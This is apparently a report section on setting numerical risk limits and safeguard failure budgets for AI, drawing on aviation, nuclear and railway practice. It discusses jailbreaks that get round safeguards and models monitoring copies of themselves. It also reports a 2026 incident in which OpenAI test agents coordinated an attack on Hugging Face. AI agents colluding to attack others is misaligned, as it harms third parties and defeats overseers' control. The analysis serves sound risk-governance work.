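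### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that developers should define thresholds primarily by the likelihood and impact of harm, as Raman and colleagues report. A risk limit can then determine where a capability threshold belongs. In the example with 20 groups, the new model raises each group's chance of success by 0.004, which adds 20 × 0.004 = 0.08 successful attacks a year. Suppose society will tolerate an increase of only 0.01. The model may then raise each group's chance by no more than

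0.01 / 20 = 0.0005

so the threshold belongs at the level of ability that would raise the chance from 0.001 to 0.0015. If the company wants to release the more capable model, its safeguards must cut the added risk by a factor of eight. This is the same calculation that a chemical company uses to find how reliable a new safety function must be.

Campos and colleagues propose the same kind of link. In their scheme, any two of the risk limit, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. It is hard to estimate how much a given ability changes an attacker's chances, so they suggest surveying experts, for example on which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The limit would then depend on those experts' judgement, as some nuclear calculations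 do.

### Would numbers help?

Supporters of numerical limits argue that companies already set a tolerance whenever they decide their safeguards are good enough. Campos and colleagues say most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is. They would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process, but want companies to publish their own figures in the meantime. A published number would also make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. Khlaaf and West also want numerical tolerances, but do not want companies to choose them.

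The main objection is that a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk. For instance, there is no relevant record of people losing control of an advanced AI system, and discrimination and human rights violations are hard to quantify. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or new disasters may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a limit of 1 in 1,000 doesn't settle whether a company may release a model.

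Assuming independence is as risky here as in the fuel-depot studies. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current risk models assume none are. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts if the steps are independent, but once in ten if the same skill decides all five. An AI system that supplies that skill could therefore add far more risk than a calculation that assumes independence would show.

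These objections are strong reasons to distrust an estimate, but weaker reasons not to state a limit. A company can say what chance of disaster it would accept and admit that it can't yet show whether its model complies. US nuclear regulators similarly used numerical goals as benchmarks without making them licensing requirements. Where estimates vary widely, the company would also need to say in advance which part of the range it will compare with the limit, such as the pessimistic end. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model is useful even before it has numbers, because it reveals assumptions, missing evidence and the steps where an attack is easiest to stop.

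### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let the companies take competitors' practices into account, and Google DeepMind added a similar clause when it revised its framework. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required.

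This can be correct for a single release, because withholding a model may protect nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But suppose five companies each have a model that would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2% to 10%. Once one company releases its model, each of the other four can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing, even though the chance of an attack remains five times what it was before the first release.

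The total can also rise in small steps. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last and developers accept each increase, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times the original. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and say that competition and the lack of a shared baseline can make it worse. They compare marginal risk with the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. But new signals usually replace the old ones, whereas a new AI model is often available alongside its predecessors and competitors. Comparing each model against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would show the accumulated increase, but that baseline becomes harder to measure as attackers come to rely on AI.

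No company can keep the total risk down by limiting only its own models. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts check the work, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance for society as a whole. They leave the choice of that tolerance to policymakers.

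## What failure budget per use would a societal risk limit give an AI system?

If policymakers chose a tolerance for AI, they could use the aircraft formula, T = H / (E × n), to convert it into a failure budget, the largest fraction of uses allowed to end in a specified harm. In the calculations below, the number of users is a figure reported by the company itself. The other inputs are illustrative, though some are round numbers taken from older industries.

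### A limit for each user

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most one in a million (10^-6) to anyone's yearly risk of death, the level that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as broadly acceptable. If a typical person uses the system 1,000 times a year, or about three times a day, the budget is

10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-9 deaths per use

The match with aviation's 10^-9 is a coincidence, because this budget covers every way a use could kill someone, not a single failure condition.

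OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them used its systems 1,000 times a year, there would be 1.2 × 10^12 uses, and a budget of 10^-9 per use would permit 1,200 deaths a year. Each user's risk would be very small, but few regulators would approve a product expected to kill 1,200 people a year. If the regulator instead allowed ten deaths a year, the budget would be 8.3 × 10^-12 per use, which is 120 times stricter.

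A fixed limit on total risk also allows a lower failure probability per use as use of the system grows. CTV News reports that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. If use per person stayed the same, the growth to 1.2 billion by the end of September would have cut the budget per use by a quarter.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a target of 10^-9 deaths per use takes 3 billion uses without a death, and OpenAI's users would reach that number in less than a day. The obstacle is detecting the deaths, because someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may die weeks later, and the developer may never hear of it or be able to tell whether the advice made a difference.

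### A limit on mass-casualty accidents

Now suppose the regulator limits accidents that kill 1,000 or more people to 10^-4 a year. HSE once called that frequency just tolerable for a considerable accident anywhere in a national reactor programme. Divided equally among 1.2 × 10^12 uses and 100 failure conditions, the number that British regulators assumed for an aircraft, the limit is

10^-4 / (1.2 × 10^12 × 100) = 8.3 × 10^-19 per use for each condition

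Confirming this would take 3.6 × 10^18 uses without a failure, or 3 million years at OpenAI's assumed rate of use. Automated testing a thousand times faster would still take 3,000 years. Testers also couldn't let an accident happen, so they would have to recognise a conversation that would have led to one.

The average over all uses is misleading because nearly all of them, such as requests for recipes, are harmless. Suppose one use in a billion is dangerous, such as a request for help with a weapon. There would then be 1,200 dangerous uses a year, and under the same yearly limit each could have an 8.3 × 10^-8 chance of ending in disaster, a billion times the average for all uses. If the developer attracted twice as many recipe requests, its failure rate per use would halve, but nobody would be safer. The FAA forbids similar averaging for aircraft faults that matter only at landing.

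Dividing the limit equally among failure conditions is no better. If 99 of the 100 conditions are nearly impossible and one is a realistic route to a biological weapon, the realistic one gets 1% of the limit and the rest goes unused. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the risk budget by component, with separate maximums for datasets, hardware and models that add up to the total. This gives each engineering team a numeric target. But a chatbot's dangerous answer may come from the combination of its data and its training, and it would then be unclear which team's budget the failure should count against.

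### A limit on the safeguards

The method that chemical plants use for protection layers starts with the dangerous events, so the harmless uses drop out. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use an AI system for a mass attack, an attempt that gets the system's help succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and the regulator tolerates 10^-3 successes a year. With no safeguards, one attack a year would succeed. The safeguards, such as the model's refusals and the monitoring of accounts, may therefore fail on no more than

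10^-3 / (1,000 × 0.001) = 10^-3

or one attempt in 1,000. This assumes that attackers who don't get the system's help never succeed. Testers who play the part of attackers could check the figure, because 3,000 realistic attempts without a failure would give 95% confidence in it.

The table changes the two estimated inputs by a factor of ten in each direction.

| Attempts a year | Chance that an assisted attempt succeeds | Safeguards may fail | Failure-free test attempts needed |
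|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If each input could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the answer could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Both inputs are hard to measure because attackers hide what they are doing and there are few records of the worst attacks. Even for cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. They also expect data on attacks made without AI to become scarcer as attackers adopt it, making AI's contribution harder to estimate.

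The budget also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each attacker rephrases a request 100 times and every version has an independent chance of getting through, the budget allows the safeguards to fail on only about 1 version in 100,000. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) may work for everyone who knows it until the developer blocks it. If attempts arrive evenly through the year, a jailbreak that works for all attackers for nine hours uses up the whole year's budget.

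A developer whose safeguards fail too often can still meet the limit by offering a less capable model. If the safeguards fail once in 100 attempts, the model must not raise an assisted attacker's chance of success above 1 in 10,000. Campos and colleagues think developers will mostly have to adjust capability, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

### Published estimates for cyberattacks

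The closest published calculation to the safeguard budget concerns cybercrime. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiplied the yearly number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does. They did this first for attacks made without AI, then for attacks made with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

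They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divided it among ten kinds of attack. Phishing for passwords, for example, accounts for 80 million attempts with a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of damage each, or $80 billion. They assumed that AI would increase the number of attacks and, for some kinds, the chance of success. If anyone could use the model through a public interface, the added damage would come to $67.9 billion a year. Getting this down to $1 billion, the damage figure in California's AI law, would mean reducing attackers' effective access to

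1 / 67.9 = 1.5%

of what they would have with the public interface.

The researchers assumed every input except the $500 billion, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added damage rises from about $14 billion to $136 billion, and the permitted access falls from 7.4% to 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues therefore strongly claim only that the added damage from public access would exceed $1 billion a year. This holds across the whole range, but it is weak evidence about catastrophes, because California's figure is for a single incident and nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that cancelled 75% of the damage from these common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

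Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that doesn't depend on this calculation. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while the earlier models they list never did. To avoid reacting to a lucky run, they count the threshold as crossed only if the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. But with the statistical method they chose, a single success always satisfies that rule.

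They could not produce a budget for biological weapons, because there is no useful record of the number of attempts, their chance of success or the casualties. For AI that speeds up AI research, they set a threshold for the pace of progress instead of harm, at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By their measure, Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.7 times the trend.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for a wider range of attacks. In seven of the nine cases, the AI models available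 at the time increased the expected damage, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, so the number of attempts may be the weakest input in the safeguard budget. The language models mostly predicted smaller effects than the experts did and were less uncertain, which is a reason to be cautious about substituting them for experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

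*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which a computer repeatedly draws values from each expert's estimates and combines them into a distribution of yearly risk, so the result is a range. A regulator could then require, for instance, that 95% of the distribution lie below the limit.

Such a calculation can still be badly wrong if it treats related inputs as independent. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 attackers are skilled. They get past the safeguards 10% of the time and then succeed 10% of the time, while the other 990 never do either. Averaged over everyone, the safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts and an assisted attempt succeeds once in 1,000, as in the original budget. But the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, 100 times the limit.

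*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which can handle this because they let one probability depend on another, here through the attacker's skill. It also collects the few numbers in companies' cyber thresholds, such as the AI company Magic's tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. If attackers responded by making ten times as many attempts, the safeguard budget would tighten from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

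### Queries, hours, years and releases

The choice of unit can change the limit by many powers of ten. The table applies a limit of 10^-4 mass-casualty accidents a year to one developer. The number of agent-hours is based on OpenAI's report, earlier in 2026, that over 2 million people a week used its coding agent, Codex, and on the assumption that each of them runs it for 500 hours a year. The ten releases a year are also an assumption.

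| Unit | Units per year | Limit per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.2 × 10^12 | 8.3 × 10^-17 |
| Agent-hour | 10^9 | 10^-13 |
| Model release | 10 | 10^-5 |
| Deployment-year | 1 | 10^-4 |

A query is a sensible unit for small, frequent harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) considers a platform where 1,000 people a day each make ten queries, or 3.65 million queries a year. It estimates expected statutory damages of around $10,000 a year, or about a quarter of a cent per query. But a query may be anything from a short question to an instruction to work for hours, and a 20-message conversation could count as one use or as 20.

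Agent-hours are closer to flight hours and suit systems that work on their own, but a faster agent can do more damage in an hour. If a new version does ten hours of the old version's work in one hour, its risk per hour is ten times higher even if its risk per task is the same.

A limit per deployment-year resembles one per reactor-year. It suits a regulator who cares about the yearly total, but it gives a small service the same allowance as one with a billion users. A limit per release is better for models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw such a model or count its later uses, so the decision to release it determines most of the risk. The limit would have to cover every year in which people might use the model.

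For rare disasters, a failure limit is most useful when stated as a yearly total or per release, because neither limit changes when people make more harmless requests. For safeguards, the natural unit is a misuse attempt, just as engineers rate an emergency brake by its failures per demand.

### Sharing the limit among developers

A limit for society has to cover every developer. If four companies share a limit of 10^-4 a year equally, each may add 2.5 × 10^-5. When a fifth enters, the equal share falls to 2 × 10^-5, and the original four must each cut their risk by 20% although their products haven't changed. If the regulator lets them keep their old shares and gives the fifth company the same, the total rises to 1.25 × 10^-4. British nuclear regulators accepted a similar rise when they set a limit for each plant. The regulator could instead reserve a fifth of the limit at the start, but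 that would leave nothing for a sixth company.

The regulator could also divide the limit by usage, which gives every company the same budget per use. The available figures are a poor basis for this. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and over a billion for Meta AI, and warns that these are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly figure. Treating the three figures as comparable would give OpenAI about 37% of the limit. If only 60% of the monthly users are active in a given week (an invented figure), OpenAI's share would be 50%.

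Usage is also a poor guide to danger. A start-up with a million users would get less than a thousandth of OpenAI's share, but its model could help a terrorist just as much. Shares based on capability would avoid this problem but might give the most dangerous models the largest allowances.

Attackers can also choose which system to use. Suppose four companies' safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, while a newcomer's fail once in ten. If all the attackers go to the newcomer, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year. This is again 100 times the limit, however careful the other four companies are. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's acknowledgement that its framework will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

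For misuse, a common minimum standard for safeguards therefore makes more sense than separate shares, and a newcomer would have to meet it before releasing a dangerous model. The standard would still depend on the number of developers. If attackers try all five systems and the safeguards fail independently, each company's safeguards may fail only once in 5,000 attempts, and a sixth company would tighten that to once in 6,000. If the same jailbreaks work on every system, an extra company adds little risk, and a limit of once in 1,000 is enough for every company.

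## Which assumptions behind the older targets hold for general-purpose AI?

The formula behind the 10^-9 target for aircraft can also be applied to an AI system, but the result is only as good as the inputs. Aviation regulators could count past accidents and flight hours. They assumed that engineers could list the serious failures, that separate parts would fail independently, that nobody was trying to cause a crash, and that each new aircraft would behave like the last. When an airliner did crash, investigators could usually find out why. No industry fully met all these conditions, but general-purpose AI falls further short on most of them.

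### The accident record

EUROCONTROL could calculate an accident rate by dividing 129 fatal airliner accidents by 378.5 million flight hours. The best-known collections of AI accidents come from the news. Aviation's safety databases inspired the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), but its compilers rely on media reports. It held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database, its contents are representative of "public incidents", which are only some of the failures that people know about. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

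The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor also counts hazards, which are potential dangers.

Neither collection has a denominator, a count of the uses in which harm could have occurred. If people use AI three times as much and journalists become twice as likely to report each accident, the number of recorded incidents rises sixfold even though the systems are no more dangerous.

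The news-based record can be checked for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California must report their collisions to the state. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month from 2019 to early 2025 into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first using the news-based database and then the state's reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable, since the database also includes crashes outside California, but someone relying on the news would still have learned almost nothing about the pattern of collisions.

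New reporting laws will help only a little. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to publish the reports. The laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events.

Even with full reporting, someone would have to choose the denominator for the failure rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) suggests three for hospitals: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient encounter in which AI is active. Suppose 1,000 patients have one encounter each, each encounter produces 200 AI outputs and five AI-assisted decisions, and 20 patients are harmed. The rate is 1 in 10,000 outputs, 1 in 250 decisions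 or 1 in 50 encounters.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing figures. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought support about suicide or self-harm. They combined estimates of how many Americans use chatbots with OpenAI's published test results for its models' answers and its report that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

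| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such an answer | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad answers rose by two-thirds, while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. A search of the OECD monitor for the same harm showed a much larger increase, from eight incidents in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

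The estimate relies on the strong assumption that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT. It also relies on OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations, so the share of bad answers in ordinary ones is probably lower. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was not. A regulator who wanted to limit deaths would also need to know how many of the 4 million bad answers contributed to a death.

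### A complete list of failures

British regulators guessed that an aircraft had 100 failure conditions, but an aircraft has a fixed set of systems, so engineers could analyse those systems one by one. Nuclear analysts had a harder task, and they learned from operating experience about failures that their early calculations had missed.

A general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of functions. If a company connects a model to its bank account, the model can fail in ways that its developer never tested. Ziosi and colleagues note that a system's capabilities depend on the user's instructions and on the tools and software around it, and that most organisations don't systematically list how people might misuse it. Jackson and colleagues add that a language model can fail in a way that hides the error, so even someone watching it may not know there is a failure to list.

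Analysts can shorten the list by starting from effects instead of causes. Aviation already does this by treating "loss of all braking" as one failure condition, however many faults could cause it. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors trace forward from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and backward from the kinds of harm that could result. The method produces a risk band for each harm, along with the assumptions behind that band.

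Such a search will find more failures, but it can't show that none remain. A regulator could allow for this by reserving part of the risk limit. In 1985 the committee that advises the NRC supported the principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any safety objective. If an AI regulator listed ten kinds of disaster and gave each 5% of its limit, half would be left for kinds it hadn't listed. The regulator would have to judge whether half is enough.

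### Independence

The older calculations often treated equipment failures as more independent than they were. At the Buncefield fuel depot, for example, poor maintenance affected two separate safeguards. The problem is worse with AI agents, because many are copies of one model and they can influence each other.

The decisions of AI agents can't always be treated as independent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That was 58% of the agents in contact, but at most 3.5% of all the agents launched. The gap may not be due entirely to the agents' influence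 on each other, because those that made contact may have been more inclined to misbehave from the start. But influence played some part, since METR also found that agents gave each other assignments.

Suppose a company requires ten agents to approve a risky action, and each has a 5% chance of approving one that it should reject. If they judge independently, all ten make this mistake about once in 10 trillion cases. If they are copies that always agree, they all make it about once in 20 cases. If they can communicate, and any agent that is wrong persuades the others, the chance is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single agent.

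One way to handle this is the FAA's rule that failures count as one unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. For AI, the rule would count all copies of a model as one component, so a developer would get no credit for using one copy to monitor another. The developer could still claim credit for a different kind of barrier, such as a spending limit enforced by the bank. The July incident is a good reason not to multiply the agents' probabilities, but it can't supply a failure rate because it was a single event in an unusual test.

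### Intelligent adversaries

US nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their safety goals, and UNISIG set no numeric target for attacks on a railway's radio link. The older targets still covered most of the risk despite these omissions. Misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so a target that excluded it would cover much less of the risk.

Analysts do quantify the risk of attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method that estimates cyberattack losses from the frequency of attempts, the chance that one succeeds and the size of the loss. With 50 attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and a loss of $200,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Touzet and colleagues point to Britain's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart by assigning each a likelihood band and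 an impact band.

Unlike brake cables, attackers respond to safeguards. If a new safeguard halves their chance of success and they try twice as often, the expected loss is still $1 million. Jackson and colleagues say that the existing methods were designed for human attackers whose behaviour is relatively stable, and can't handle AI systems that carry out attacks themselves.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine only the direction of the trend, which should be easier than estimating a probability. They couldn't do so for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they are doing and most failed attempts go unreported. For voice-cloning fraud, they reached an answer only by counting potential targets instead of actual ones.

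A limit on how often safeguards fail per attempt, like the one in the worked budgets, avoids part of this problem because testers can make the attempts themselves. The regulator still has to assume how many real attempts there will be, but it can state that assumption openly and revise it. Testers also need to repeat the tests regularly, because a safeguard that worked last year may not stop newer attacks.

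### A stable design

Airliner designs change slowly, which is one reason service experience with older ones helps to show that new ones are safe. AI models can change within months. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and updated it in October.

Even one such change can greatly alter the failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues interpret OpenAI's tests as showing that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these figures, a failure rate measured in the first half of 2025 would have been more than seven times the rate at the end of the year.

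Abraham and colleagues assume that self-driving companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which is reasonable because a company that did so would soon have more crashes. But a general-purpose model can become more dangerous by becoming more capable. A version that knows more biology is more useful both to a medical researcher and to someone trying to make a weapon.

Heavy use partly makes up for a model's short time in service. At the 1.2 × 10^12 uses a year assumed for OpenAI, two months contain 2 × 10^11 uses. If OpenAI saw no cases of a particular failure in those uses, and would have noticed one, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1.5 × 10^-11 per use. A model can therefore build up a good record on common, visible failures before its successor arrives. But if the target is at most one disaster in 10,000 years, even two years without a disaster are almost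 no evidence that the model meets it.

### Bounded harm and a clear cause

The number of people on board limits most of the harm an airliner crash can do. The assumption of limited harm fits nuclear accidents less well, because nobody can identify which later cancers they caused, and the US safety goals left out contaminated land.

AI has no obvious upper limit on harm. If a regulator drew a line like Farmer's with a steepness of 1, each tenfold band of death tolls would contribute the same expected number of deaths per year. Accidents that kill between 1 and 1,000 people fill three bands. Extending the line to the population of the world adds nearly seven more, which more than triples the total expected deaths permitted per year. A steeper line would keep that total down, but the frequencies it set for the largest disasters would be too low for anyone to check.

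Other harms don't occur as separate accidents that can be counted. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, yet nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. If such software rejects a few more qualified women than men at each company, the applicants may never find out. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events than slow, diffuse ones, so surveys and companies' own data are better sources for these harms.

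A count of bad outcomes also doesn't show what caused them. If 20 of 1,000 patients come to harm after their doctors consult an AI system, the system may have caused all 20 cases or none, and it may have prevented others. Santoro points out that only a controlled comparison with unassisted care could settle this.

Responsibility is just as hard to assign. The company that trained the model, the firm that built it into hospital software and the doctor who accepted its advice may all have contributed to a failure. Sometimes nobody can be held to a target. Abraham and colleagues contrast the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, after which Uber immediately suspended its tests, with deepfake software that developers had copied thousands of times before anyone tried to govern it.

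Railways found a practical way to divide responsibility by making signalling suppliers answerable for false green signals instead of collisions. An AI developer could likewise accept a limit on how often its system recommends a dangerous dose, and the hospital could estimate how often staff would act on the mistake. This works for errors that an observer can recognise at once. It is much less useful for hiring, where each decision may look reasonable and the unfairness appears only across many decisions.

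### The case for setting targets anyway

The NRC set its nuclear safety goals before it had good data. In 1979 its advisory committee acknowledged that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would still be useful yardsticks for that judgement. The NRC tried out its 1983 goals for two years without using them to license plants. Its staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. An AI regulator could compare past model releases with trial goals in the same way. It would have less to work with, because the NRC already had a method for calculating the risks of reactor accidents, while Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on how to model the risks of AI.

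Several of the assumptions that fail for general-purpose AI hold for an AI system that does only one job. The table compares a general-purpose chatbot with an imaginary system that only checks prescriptions for a group of hospitals.

| Assumption | General-purpose chatbot | Prescription checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | News reports, with no count of uses | Hospitals can count prescriptions and the errors they discover |
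| List of failures | Open-ended | Mainly wrong drugs, doses and combinations |
| Independence | Copies share the same weaknesses | A pharmacist also checks, but may come to rely on the system |
| No adversary | Many people have reasons to misuse it | Few people do |
| Stable design | The developer may replace it within months | Hospitals can keep one version until the next passes their tests |
| Bounded harm | No obvious maximum | One patient per error, though the error may recur |

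With some invented figures, the hospitals can carry the derivation through. They issue 2 million prescriptions a year, of which 1 in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and 1 in 100 of these mistakes would kill the patient if nobody caught it. That would be 20 deaths a year. If the hospitals will tolerate one death in ten years from mistakes that the system misses, it may miss no more than

0.1 / 20 = 0.005

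or 1 dangerous mistake in 200. They can check this with 95% confidence by giving it 600 realistic prescriptions that contain dangerous mistakes and seeing whether it catches them all. When the developer changes the model, they can repeat the test in an afternoon. But this target protects only the hospitals' patients. If the developer also offers the same model to the public as a chatbot, the prescription test is no evidence about what an attacker could do with it.

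Experts can supply provisional inputs where there is no record. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, like the formal procedures in nuclear studies, with attention to the experts' calibration, meaning whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues say the analyst should give no estimate if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The safeguard budget for a mass attack would get no estimate under this rule, because its range ran from 1 failure in 10 attempts to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 10,000.

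Experts' record of predicting AI progress is a reason for caution. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and proven forecasters how likely it was that an AI system would perform at gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it about a 9% chance and the forecasters about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests.

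These forecasts covered only what models would be able to do, and someone who underestimates how fast models improve may still judge correctly how much a given model would help an attacker. But the number of capable attackers depends on what models can do, so a limit based on such forecasts could be out of date soon after a regulator adopts it. In 1981, the nuclear industry proposed a three-year trial of its numbers. A provisional estimate for AI should probably expire within months, or as soon as a developer releases a substantially more capable model.
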